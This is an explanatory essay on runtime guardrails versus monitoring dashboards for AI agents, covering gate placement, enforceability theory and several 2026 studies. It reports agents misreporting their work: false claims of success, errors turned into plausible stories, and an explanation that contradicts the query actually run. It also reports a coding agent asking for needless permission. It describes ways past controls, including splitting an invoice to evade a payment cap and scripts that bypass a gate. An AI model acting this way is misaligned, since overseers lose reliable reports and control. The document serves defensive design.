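# Runtime guardrails and monitoring dashboards for AI agents: what each can detect, what each can stop, and where people should decide

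## What is the difference between watching an AI agent and controlling it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools to do things like search files, run commands, send emails and pay invoices. Organisations can supervise agents in two ways. A dashboard shows people records, charts and alerts about what the agent has done, but cannot itself change anything. A runtime guardrail sits outside the model, checks the agent while it works, and can allow, block, change or halt an action. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) similarly uses "runtime guardrail" for mechanisms that intervene during execution, and excludes policy documents, organisational processes and audits after the fact.

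The two designs are easy to confuse because they often use the same stream of events. Understanding how they differ requires knowing how an agent takes a step.

### The agent's cycle

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around the model, called the harness, turns that text into actions. It builds the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it answers. When the model requests an action, known as a tool call, the harness carries it out and returns the result.

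OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this cycle for Codex, the company's family of software agents. After reading its context, the model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the earlier text and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model stops requesting tools and writes a message to the user. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses the same loop for agents that act in the physical world, but limits the model to one call per turn because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

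Each turn runs from context to proposed call to execution to result. A proposed call is only text and has no effect on the world until the harness executes it.

Nobody fixes an agent's sequence of calls in advance. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) report runs ranging from a handful of steps to thousands, and note that the same agent may take different routes through the same task on different days. An auditor can read an ordinary payroll program's workflow beforehand, but an agent has no single workflow to read, so supervision has to happen during the run or after it.

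### One payment, followed twice

Koch works through the example of a purchasing agent that compares quotes and drafts orders, but needs a person's approval for purchases above EUR 5,000. To extend this example, suppose the agent can also pay invoices and proposes to pay one for EUR 7,200 that nobody has approved.

With only a dashboard in place, the harness executes the call. The bank accepts the transfer, and the confirmation goes into the model's context and the log. A little later the payment appears on the dashboard, perhaps flagged by an alert set at EUR 5,000. If an employee sees that the approval is missing and has the authority to call the bank, the money may be recovered, but the agent may have paid twenty more invoices by then.

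A gate is a runtime guardrail that decides, before an action takes effect, whether to allow it. If the same cycle has a gate, the harness must submit the proposed call to it first. The gate compares 7,200 with 5,000, finds no approval on file, and keeps the instruction from reaching the bank by either refusing the call or holding it until a person decides.

The gate has to decide before the action runs, so it can't use the outcome. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) lists the inputs for this kind of gate as the user's request, the proposed call, the policy, the visible state of the system before the action, and the description of the tool. In one of its examples, which is similar to the invoice case, a policy permits the transfer tool but the amount exceeds the limit, so a check on the tool's name alone would let the payment through.

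*Sapien* (2026) presents a policy engine for agents and shows how the attachment works in practice. The harness calls the engine when a user's request arrives and before each tool call. It calls the engine again after an allowed call returns its result, so that the engine can update its history of the run. When the engine rejects a call, it returns a message identifying which argument failed which condition. The model can then ask for approval, but it can also split the invoice into two payments of EUR 3,600, and a gate that checks each call in isolation would allow both. Only a gate that keeps a history and has a rule about totals can detect the split.

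When an agent deletes a database, a dashboard can show the exact time, the command and the agent's identity, which helps whoever restores the backup, if there is one. A gate can prevent the deletion by refusing the command, but only if the command passes through it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to execute code can, in principle, bypass the gate by writing a script that calls a tool directly. The database's own log might still record the deletion and send it to the dashboard. The coverage of a monitor or guardrail is the share of an agent's actions that pass a point where it can check them, and it can differ widely between the dashboard and the gate.

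### Open, closed and nested loops

A control engineering textbook from Pearson defines a controller as open-loop if it computes its action without using any measurement of the output it controls, and closed-loop, or feedback, if it measures that output and uses the measurement. A heater on a timer is open-loop. A thermostat is closed-loop because it senses the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and senses again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for a textbook on feedback, calls this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation the central concept in control. It also lists drawbacks of feedback, which can make a system unstable and carry sensor noise into its behaviour. Similarly, a guardrail that misreads harmless calls can disrupt an agent's work.

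A dashboard provides sensing, and alerts add a little computing, but neither provides actuation. A person who reads the alerts and shuts the agent down completes the control loop. That loop is slow and unreliable because the person has to be at the screen, notice the alert, judge it correctly and reach the switch before the harm is done, all while the agent keeps working. A gate, by contrast, makes the action wait. It is therefore more useful to ask who or what acts on a product's readings, when, and how reliably than to ask whether the product is a dashboard or a guardrail.

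The agent's own cycle is already a loop, which complicates matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), treats the model as an open-loop component. The model sees only the part of the situation that the harness puts into its context, keeps no other memory between steps, and can correct itself only through the results that the harness feeds back. In this account, the harness closes the loop. But that loop mainly serves the task. If the task is to pay the invoices, a payment of EUR 7,200 that goes through counts as progress. Supervision adds a second comparison, against a limit rather than the task's goal.

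By the strict definition, a gate that refuses one call and ends the run is hardly a feedback controller either, because it measures a proposed call but not the effect of any action. The gate becomes part of a feedback loop when the model receives the refusal and the gate checks its next proposal, or when results update the gate's history, as they do in *Sapien*.

Most serious designs put a fast loop inside a slow one. In the fast loop of the *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) prototype, a governance layer checks each of the agent's requests before execution starts. A watcher then follows signals such as timeouts and the number of retries, and the layer can pause the run, stop it, roll it back or call for help. In the slow loop, people use an audit trace of every event to debug and to refine the policy.

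*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives a concrete version of the slow loop. Customers choose the tools for their own agents, so a guardrail vendor cannot list every possible action beforehand. When an agent attempts an action that the system has no definition for, the system refuses it and shows the refusal to an operator. The operator then defines the action, and from then on a rule can govern it. But once people can change definitions, an action's name in an old record no longer shows what the name meant at the time. The paper's remedy is to freeze each version of a definition and have every record point to the version in force when the record was made.

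*Faramesh* (2026), which describes another system for controlling what agents execute, raises a related problem. People considering a stricter rule will want to know whether past actions would have passed under it. *Faramesh* argues that they cannot learn this from ordinary traces, which preserve neither the action in a standard form nor the context of the decision. If that is right, the quality of the records limits how well people can revise the rules. Although a dashboard cannot stop a payment that has already gone out, its records may affect which payments the gate holds in the future.

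### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, after reviewing writing on management and AI and finding the use of these terms muddled. They define control as operational, meaning that it is part of the technology or the way people work with it, and that it acts before or during operation. Oversight is a function of policy and governance, or takes place after the fact, or both. They call the two together "supervision". Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight often works by detecting them, repairing them or giving people reasons to avoid future ones.

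A gate is control in this sense, and a monthly audit of the log is oversight. A live dashboard with an employee who can interrupt the agent falls in between. Manheim and Homewood call this active oversight, and the employee exercises control by intervening.

They claim that all preventive oversight ultimately needs control. One of their examples is anomaly detection, where nobody watches continuously but an alert calls in a person to intervene. Without a means of intervening, that person can only watch the accident happen. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release, also depends on control, because somebody has to fix or contain the weaknesses the testers find. The claim is close to true by definition, since preventing an event means changing what would otherwise have happened, which is roughly what they mean by control. That makes it hard to dispute, but it leaves open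 how good the control has to be.

They also don't treat oversight as inferior to control. Banks catch some frauds late and still reverse the transfer. Reviews after the fact give managers a reason to reduce risks, help a firm avoid repeating a failure, and warn other firms. Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot. Those limits are easy to define for a fuel injection pump, but often not for a general-purpose agent.

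The classification also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty items. This could be called a machine with an overseer, or a single system with a human in the loop, meaning that the output waits for a person's decision. They accept both descriptions, and ask only that the people in charge state clearly which method they use and how it meets its purpose. This seems right, but a firm could then treat its dashboard and the person watching it as one system and call that control, even though the label doesn't affect whether a faulty item leaves the factory.

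Manheim and Homewood mention in passing that multiplying coverage, detection and remediation can be useful where no other quantitative measure of supervision exists. For agents, detection is the share of rule-breaking actions that the check recognises among those it covers, and remediation is the share of recognised cases in which a person or system prevents or undoes the harm. The product is the share of all rule-breaking actions that end without lasting harm. The figures below are invented.

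| | Coverage | Detection | Remediation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.076 |
| Gate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.40 |

The dashboard is weak in remediation. It covers nearly everything and detects four in five violations, but people repair only a tenth of those it detects. Even a perfect detector would raise the product of coverage, detection and remediation only to 0.095. The gate stops every violation it detects, but its coverage is low because half of all violations take a route without a gate. Raising its coverage to 0.95 would bring the product to 0.76.

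If people could undo more than about 53 per cent of the violations that the dashboard reveals, the dashboard would rank above this gate. That may be realistic for edits to a document with a version history, but it is much less so for emails to customers. The measure is also crude because it counts a duplicate invoice and a deleted database as one violation each, and leaves out the permitted actions that a gate stops by mistake.

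### From the reference monitor to agent guardrails

The idea of a checkpoint that every action must pass is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, considered how people with different security clearances could share a computer when one of them might be hostile. Keeping outsiders out was no defence against such a user, who already had legitimate access and could run his own programs. The study proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is allowed to do.

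Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The study then assessed GCOS III, a commercial operating system, against these requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the system suspended that check while its supervisor program worked on the user's behalf, so the check did not always run. Treating the supervisor itself as the monitor would fail the third requirement, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

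These requirements apply to agents with little change. Always invoking the check means a coverage of 1. Kaptein and colleagues also require this when they distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without passing through it. They concede that this is an unproven assumption about the architecture for agents that can run code. A guardrail that compares an amount with a limit easily meets the requirement to be small enough to test, but one that relies on a second language model to judge the first does not.

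Several 2026 papers contrast this tradition with observability, engineers' term for collecting logs, traces and measurements from running software. *Faramesh* calls observability advisory because nothing consults it while the system could still refuse an action. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) calls such tools for agents "inherently retrospective". Kaptein and colleagues agree that checking logs afterwards can only detect violations. They add that a firm renting an agent from a third party may have no other option, since the provider may expose logs but no place to attach a gate.

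Some of these claims come from people with a stake in the answer. *Faramesh* presents its own system, Kaptein and Khan both list the company Kyvvu as an affiliation, and Cruz is arguing for a new layer of software. The point about timing holds regardless, because a record of an effect can't exist before the effect. But "inherently" goes too far. Cruz's paper describes VIGIL, a program that reads an agent's logs, looks for anomalies, and can start a repair or call a person. Cruz does not count it as true runtime control because it works mainly from outside the agent's loop and acts after a failure. That objection is decisive for a payment that can't be reversed, but it matters much less for an agent that slowly drifts off its task over three hundred steps, where a correction at step ten is early enough.

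## What can a dashboard see that a guardrail cannot, and the reverse?

A guardrail's position determines which actions it can check, and a dashboard can show only what some component recorded. A dashboard can combine records from many places and many months, while a guardrail has to allow or block one action using the information available at that moment. However, a guardrail can check the full proposed call, and some can run their own tests before letting a result through.

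### Gateway, harness and kernel

Many agents reach their tools through tool servers, which are programs that offer functions such as "pay invoice" to a harness. A gateway sits between the harness and those servers and reads each request sent through it. For the unapproved invoice of EUR 7,200, it would read the payment tool's name, the payee and the amount. It wouldn't receive the user's instructions unless the harness passed them along, and it can't check actions that don't involve a server behind it.

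A check inside the harness has more context because it reads the tool's name and arguments alongside the session so far. It could therefore detect that the user only wanted a list of unpaid invoices. It also covers tools that run on the same machine and never involve a gateway. However, it only checks calls as the harness sends them out, so it misses some effects that don't begin with such a call.

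The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs must go through it to open files, start other programs or use the network, so a monitor placed there covers almost everything an agent does on that machine. At that level, though, most of an action's meaning is lost. The monitor would record that some process connected to the bank's address, but not the amount, the tool or the session. It would also record similar connections by programs unrelated to the agent.

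To measure these differences, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares eight designs for placing controls, from no control to enforcement in the kernel, across 15 kinds of path by which a model's decision can turn into an effect. For each pair, it determines whether the design checks the path, leaves it unchecked, or blocks it by other means, such as a network rule that refuses all direct connections. It marks a result as conditional if it depends on how a firm configures its system.

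| Position | Paths checked, of 15 | What it can read | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gateway | 1 | Content and metadata of requests to remote tool servers | Session context, and anything that doesn't go through it |
| Gateway that also handles local tool servers | 3 | The same, for all tool servers | The same |
| Harness permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments, session context | Effects that don't start with a call from the harness |
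| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses, history of processes | Tool, session and content |

These counts come from analysing the designs and exclude the conditional cases. Five of the 15 paths cross no checkpoint in any design below the kernel. Adding a gateway to harness permissions therefore gives more information about the same five paths but covers no additional ones. The kernel position misses tools that run entirely in the harness's memory, which harness permissions check. Most of the products Toyoda and colleagues surveyed are in the positions with narrower coverage, and gateways are the largest group.

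They then ran the designs with real products. A program replayed the same 15 actions each time, with no language model involved, while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. Before each run, the program attempted an action the policy prohibited and continued only after the control had refused it and logged the refusal. Anyone who deploys a guardrail could run the same check, since a control that has started may not be enforcing anything yet.

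The workload consisted of seven tool calls and eight other actions, which included writing files and opening network connections. Harness permissions plus a gateway checked all the tool calls and none of the other actions. ActPlane, a control that enforces rules in the kernel, checked none of the tool calls and seven of the other actions, allowing six and denying one. It left one network action unchecked because it had no hook (point of attachment in the kernel) for it. Between them, the two set-ups checked 14 of the 15 actions. This supports the authors' advice to combine a control in the harness with one in the kernel, although they ran the two separately.

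Toyoda and colleagues report that the runs confirmed their analysis, but that is a generous reading of the kernel result. In their analysis, the kernel position checks both kinds of tool call in the workload, but the product they measured checked neither. They explain that 13 paths is the most the position allows, and that a product covers only the operations it has hooks for. That is reasonable, but it means a buyer should ask about a product's hooks rather than its position. The workload also exercised only four of the 15 paths, so most of the analysis remains untested. And "checked" means only that an action reached a control, so a control that allowed the unapproved EUR 7,200 would still count as having checked it.

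### Patterns that no single action shows

Some problems, such as the split invoice, appear only when several actions are considered together. A gate that keeps a history can catch them, but somebody has to decide beforehand how far back the history goes, whose actions it includes and what pattern counts as a violation. With stored records, people can decide later what to look for.

Stored records can reveal a gradual decline over weeks, as a case from spring 2026 shows. Programmers were complaining that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse, and Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, had enough stored sessions to check. Her team analyzed 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, according to Highload's *Claude Code*. The average number of times the agent read code before making an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform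 complex engineering tasks* reports that "stop-hook violations", in which the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission, rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. An ordinary permission check would have let the hasty edits through, because the agent had permission to edit. The violation count, though, came from a guardrail. A stop hook is a check that runs when the agent tries to finish, and counting its interventions produced data for monitoring.

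The records showed the decline more clearly than its cause. Laurenzo linked it to an update that hid the model's reasoning, but Anthropic replied that this setting only affected what the interface displayed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced users' complaints to three other changes. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. A 26 March update was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept losing track of why it had done things. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to write more briefly, which made the code worse.

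The March bug got past Anthropic's human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and its staff's own use of the product. Each of the three changes affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, which Anthropic at first struggled to tell from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic says it was able to find the causes because users sent in feedback and reproducible examples. AMD may have had an easier job because it was looking at one group's work, while Anthropic was looking at all its users' work mixed together.

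Other patterns appear only across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on the answers. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is harmless on its own. It became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic says it connected the accounts through network addresses, request metadata and, in one campaign, shared payment methods. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and uses the accusation to argue for export controls, so the attribution deserves some caution, but the point about detection doesn't depend on who held the accounts. A check that reads one prompt, or even one account's full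 history, lacks the information to detect such a pattern.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) makes this argument about misuse in general. If somebody splits a harmful task into innocent requests, the provider has to keep a record of requests across separate users and sessions to detect it. The paper gives the example of people who seek remote jobs under false identities and ask a model for help with interview questions and cover letters, none of which reveals the fraud on its own.

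It also matters when a monitor recognises such a sequence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) collects about 6,200 transcripts and marks a window in the harmful ones, from the agent's first commitment to the harmful goal until it carries the goal out. The paper then checks whether a monitor first identifies the harm inside that window, while a guardrail still has time to act. A later alarm is useful only for repairs. What the monitors looked at also made a large difference. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means perfectly separating harmful from harmless transcripts, monitors that looked at the agent's actions scored 0.95 for split-up requests and 0.99 for malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Monitors that looked at content scored 0.52 on the planted instructions.

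### Wrong results behind a normal status code

Web software answers each request with a status code, and 200 means the request succeeded. *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that current monitoring tools, such as Prometheus and Datadog, define success at this level, but the content of an exchange with a language model can be wrong even when every code is normal.

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested how often this happens with 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query databases. Eleven answered at least one plausible mistake with code 200 and a result that didn't match the request. Typically, the request misnamed a filter and the API ignored that filter. Some resulting counts were up to 691 times too large.

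Neither a dashboard nor an ordinary gate would catch an API that ignores a filter. The request is permissible, the response is well formed and the log records a success, so even a careful reader of the log may notice nothing odd. Dip and colleagues therefore have the harness send extra queries. Suppose a catalogue has 150 liver samples, 60 of them from women. When the agent requests the number of liver samples from women, the harness also requests the number not from women and the total. A working API returns 60, 90 and 150, and the first two add up to the third. An API that ignores the filter on sex returns 150 each time. Those counts don't add up, so the harness can detect the error without having the correct count.

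Without protection, seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) gave wrong answers in 74.0 per cent of the runs with planted faults. This fell to 1.7 per cent when the harness ran its checks and withheld the results that failed. Three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models gave wrong answers in 70.2 per cent of runs without protection, so a stronger model alone didn't solve the problem. With the checks, this fell to 0.5 per cent. The drawback is that the agents mostly ended up saying they couldn't determine the count. A much simpler check, which compares requests with the API's published list of parameters, did about as well as the full system in a test on nine real APIs with one filter name deliberately changed in the documentation. It left 21.0 per cent of answers wrong, against 21.3 per cent for the full system and 89.8 per cent with no protection.

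Warning the agent that a count had failed, without blocking it, left 70.1 per cent of answers wrong. When a second language model acted as judge without the results of the extra queries, 70.8 per cent were wrong, even when the harness blocked on its verdict. Blocking and evidence each achieved little alone. A guardrail has an advantage over a dashboard here because it can query the database while the agent waits. A monitoring program could run the same queries later, but by then the agent would have used the number.

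Records help more when the fault lies in the agent's own work. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent that claimed in its explanation to have excluded trial accounts, but ran a query that included them. The error isn't visible in the final answer, but anyone who compares the explanation with the stored query can find it. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 execution traces (about one in six) from seven agent frameworks. The tasks came from two security-focused datasets, so the rate may be quite different for other work.

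### What dashboards leave out

Agents produce far more records than people can read. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examines a sample of records from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for June 2026. The sample alone contained 13 million sessions and 761 million model calls. If one session in 10,000 went badly wrong, that would be 1,300 sessions, and a dashboard would still show a success rate of 99.99 per cent. People have to rely on summaries and alerts, so what they see depends on whoever chose what to summarise.

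The success rate may be wrong if it depends on what agents report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the actual state of the system. In AppWorld, a set of test tasks involving personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8 per cent of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. A dashboard that relied on those signals would count most of those failures as successes. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal assistant that had been running since March 2026 with 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. In the failures that Wu considers most dangerous, the model turned an error into a fluent, plausible story and delivered it to the user. This is one researcher's study of one system, but it illustrates how an agent can run normally by every technical measure and still produce bad work.

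Logs also have gaps, because a guardrail's log contains only the actions that reached the guardrail. In the *guardscope* run with harness permissions and a gateway, a dashboard that relied on those controls' own records would have shown seven actions, all of them checked, and omitted the other eight, so coverage would have looked perfect. For this reason, Toyoda and colleagues treat a control's records as claims and compare them with what the kernel sensor recorded.

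Some gaps in logs are deliberate. SyFI Lab's *TraceLab* (2026) published records of its researchers' own daily work with coding agents after removing sensitive content, such as the inputs and outputs of tool calls. That makes sense for a public dataset, but a firm that did the same to its internal logs would know only that the agent had called the payment tool, not that it had paid EUR 7,200.

Cost is another reason why firms don't keep everything. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, consider a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. They argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and that the data sit with several parties who don't share them. They give no figures for storage, but they report that Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for its policy-violation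 classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent, by running a light check on all traffic and a more computationally intensive one on whatever that flagged. The scattered data may be the harder problem, since a firm can't fix it by spending more on its own servers.

### Would limits make monitoring unnecessary?

One response to these gaps is to restrict agents instead of watching them. Srikumar and Nguyen discuss this objection to monitoring, which favours capability limits and sandboxes (closed environments that cut a program off from the rest of a system). An agent without a payment tool can't pay the wrong invoice, so nobody has to check its logs for that mistake. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) offers some support for putting the effort into the running system. In its controlled tests, agents completed tasks just as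 well with trace recording switched off. Checking results during the run cut silent failures to zero, compared with 13.2 to 17.6 per cent for methods without such checks.

Srikumar and Nguyen agree that limits matter, but reply that relying on limits alone means assuming people can predict every failure. They say monitoring exists for the failures people can't predict.

This seems hasty, because people setting a limit need to foresee the harm but not its cause. A cap of EUR 5,000 on unapproved payments works whether the agent has misread an invoice, followed a planted instruction or failed in some way nobody has thought of. In the *guardscope* runs, a network rule blocked both direct connections without any policy having to judge them. The checks on API results also gave some protection against types of fault they were not designed for, where the harness alone cut wrong answers from 61.1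 to 24.5 per cent. That is still much worse than the 1.7 per cent on the faults that Dip and colleagues designed for, so predicting faults still helps.

The case for dashboards is stronger when a failure stays within the guardrail's limits, as Claude Code's decline did. A firm can't forbid its coding agent to edit code, and it would struggle to write a rule against careless editing. But if it has kept records of the agent's tool calls, a dashboard can show after a month that the agent reads much less before each edit.

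That proviso complicates Srikumar and Nguyen's advice that firms concentrate monitoring on high-stakes uses and not log every reasoning step and tool call. The advice is probably sensible given the costs, but it requires firms to decide in advance which details will matter, so monitoring depends on foresight too. It is easier to predict which uses have high stakes than how an agent will fail, but a firm that had not logged routine tool calls could not have done AMD's analysis.

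Monitoring can also find an unforeseen failure without preventing it. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Better monitoring might have shortened the exposure, but only a limit on the agent's access to data could have prevented it. The case for relying on limits first is strong for harms that a firm can name in advance and can't undo, such as a leak or a large transfer. It is much weaker for a gradual loss of quality, because the firm may not know what to forbid until it has looked at the records.

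## Which rules can a runtime guardrail enforce?

A gate may be unable to enforce a rule even when the firm knows what it wants to forbid. Whether an action breaks the rule may depend on what happens later, or the violation may come from an event that software can't prevent. Computer scientists worked out most of the theory of enforceable rules for ordinary programs long before anyone built AI agents, and much of it applies to agents too.

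### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and reference monitors like Anderson's are examples. Schneider showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Any violation of a safety property shows in a finite stretch of behaviour. "No payment above EUR 5,000 without approval" is a safety property because a run breaks the rule when the payment goes out, and no later step can undo the breach.

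The monitor has access only to the steps so far and the one the program is about to take, so it has to judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs the program might have produced. It can't let a run break the rule and rely on a later step to correct the violation, because the program may stop before then. If it rejects a run, it has to do so after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

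In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. From then on it allows everything except sending. A guardrail could use the same two states to stop an assistant from emailing anyone after it has opened the customer database.

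A promise that something good will eventually happen is not a safety property. Schneider's example is a seller who must serve every customer who has paid. Once the seller takes the money, a monitor can block every action except serving the customer, but the seller can still shut down without doing so. No finite record can prove that the seller has broken the promise, because the service could always come later.

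Rules about information flow fail for another reason. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the program would have produced with a different secret. Suppose an assistant offers later appointments to customers with a certain illness. An email offering Thursday is harmless by itself, and somebody would have to compare it with other customers' emails to find the leak.

Firms can sometimes get around this by enforcing a stronger rule. For example, a gate that blocks all emails after the assistant opens the customer database prevents it from leaking what it read there by email. But the gate also blocks harmless emails. In the extreme case, a gate that permits nothing satisfies every safety property.

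### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, brings this theory to agents, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user. It has three rules:

- Never email personal data to a recipient who isn't on the approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed cap to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes access, send nothing further.

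The revocation rule works like Schneider's two-state monitor. The gate keeps a flag, sets it when the user revokes access, and refuses every send from then on. The hard part is defining "send". Schneider warns that the rule has to cover every route a program could use to send a message, and that some routes may be hard to find. For an agent, these routes might include uploading a file to a shared folder or running a script that posts to a website.

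For the cap, the gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day. Before a transfer of amount v, it tests whether spent + v ≤ c, where "spent" is what that recipient has already received that day and c is the cap. If the test succeeds, the gate allows the transfer and adds v to the counter. Otherwise it blocks the transfer and leaves the counter alone. Here is how this would work with a cap of EUR 5,000 and an agent that tries to split the EUR 7,200 invoice:

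| Day | Proposed transfer | Spent before | Spent + v | Decision | Spent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 3,600 to supplier A | 0 | 3,600 | Allow | 3,600 |
| Monday | 3,600 to supplier A | 3,600 | 7,200 | Block | 3,600 |
| Monday | 1,400 to supplier A | 3,600 | 5,000 | Allow | 5,000 |
| Monday | 2,000 to supplier B | 0 | 2,000 | Allow | 2,000 |
| Tuesday | 3,600 to supplier A | 0 | 3,600 | Allow | 3,600 |

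The gate applied its rule correctly, but supplier A still received EUR 8,600 in two days. The rule allows an agent to pay the whole invoice in two halves, one before midnight and one after. A cap per invoice would close this gap. The gate also depends on correct data. Ray has a trusted clock supply the date, because an agent that could set the date could start a new counter at any time. A supplier with two bank accounts would cause a similar problem if the gate treated them as two recipients.

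Part of the personal-data rule is just as easy to enforce, because the gate can look up the recipient on the approved list. But comparing values can't show whether the email contains personal data. A pattern matcher can find a passport number, but it would miss "the colleague who went on leave after her diagnosis", which may identify someone without a name or number. It could also flag a phone number that may be a shop's public line. The gate therefore needs a judge, meaning a classifier or language model that scores the text, and it blocks the email when the score reaches a threshold. The judge will miss some violations and flag some harmless emails.

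This rule is still a safety property, since the run breaks it when the email goes out, but the violation is hard to recognise. A firm could avoid the judge by using a stricter rule that needs no interpretation, such as banning emails to unapproved recipients once the assistant has opened any customer's file.

Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues for a position that favours such substitutes. Enforcement must remain formal, meaning that ordinary software checks precisely specified rules. Language models would help to translate requirements from plain English and to predict problems, and the system would discard any suggestion it couldn't verify. This would keep the language model's errors out of the decision to block, but a bad translation could still produce the wrong rule, so Ferrando wants people to validate the translations. The paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments.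 Formal enforcement can also make an assistant less useful. An assistant that can't reply to a new customer after opening her file won't help her much, so many firms will probably prefer to have a language model judge each action, even though it makes mistakes.

### Ray's first theorem

In Ray's theorem, a gate enforces a rule if it is both sound and transparent. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters an action in a run that obeys the rule. Either quality is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

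The statement needs some notation. P is the rule, written as the set of action sequences it permits, and Good(P) is the set of finite sequences that haven't yet broken it. T stands for the tests the gate can perform, such as comparing a counter with a fixed number. Π stands for the yes-or-no facts that the gate receives from outside and treats as true, such as "this email contains personal data". RA[T; Π] is what a register automaton can recognise with those tests and facts. A register automaton is a simple machine with a finite number of states, a few registers that store values such as a user's name, and counters like those for the daily cap. For any rule that permits at least one sequence, the theorem is:

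P is enforceable by such a gate ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].

A gate of this type can enforce a rule without disturbing permitted behaviour if and only if every violation shows up in finite time and the gate can recognise it using its memory, tests and outside facts.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and refuses any action that would take the sequence out of Good(P). For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a rule that isn't a safety property. Then some endless sequence breaks the rule even though every finite prefix of it could still continue in a permitted way. Transparency requires the gate to allow each action in this sequence, because a permitted run could begin with the actions up to and including that one. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden sequence, which contradicts soundness.

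Letting the gate decide partly at random or replace actions doesn't extend the range of rules it can enforce. Replacing an action may still inconvenience the user less than refusing it, for example if the gate saves an email as a draft instead of sending it.

Ray credits earlier work with the classical results on enforcement. Π is the useful addition for agents because it separates whether a gate could enforce a rule from whether the facts the gate relies on are right. The cap and the revocation rule need no judgement about meaning. A gate can enforce the personal-data rule only if it gets a perfect answer about each email. No judge provides that, so a vendor couldn't cite the theorem as evidence that its product enforces such a rule.

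Soundness also covers every possible series of proposals, including those from an agent that changes its behaviour after a refusal. If every transfer goes through the gate, the assistant can't exceed a recipient's daily cap by retrying, rewording or splitting a transfer.

A firm may also want to check its rules before using them, for example to see whether a rule can ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can always answer this question if the rule language has two counters that rules can increase, decrease and test for zero. Such counters can simulate any computer program, so answering the question would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no program can always do. A gate can still enforce these rules one step at a time.

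Caps and quotas avoid the problem because their counters only go up, and the gate compares them only with fixed numbers. Once a counter exceeds its cap, its exact value no longer matters, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. A rule that supplier A must never receive more than supplier B is not among the rules that Ray proves checkable, because it compares two counters. This is a good reason to prefer plain caps where they are sufficient.

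### Payments that await confirmation

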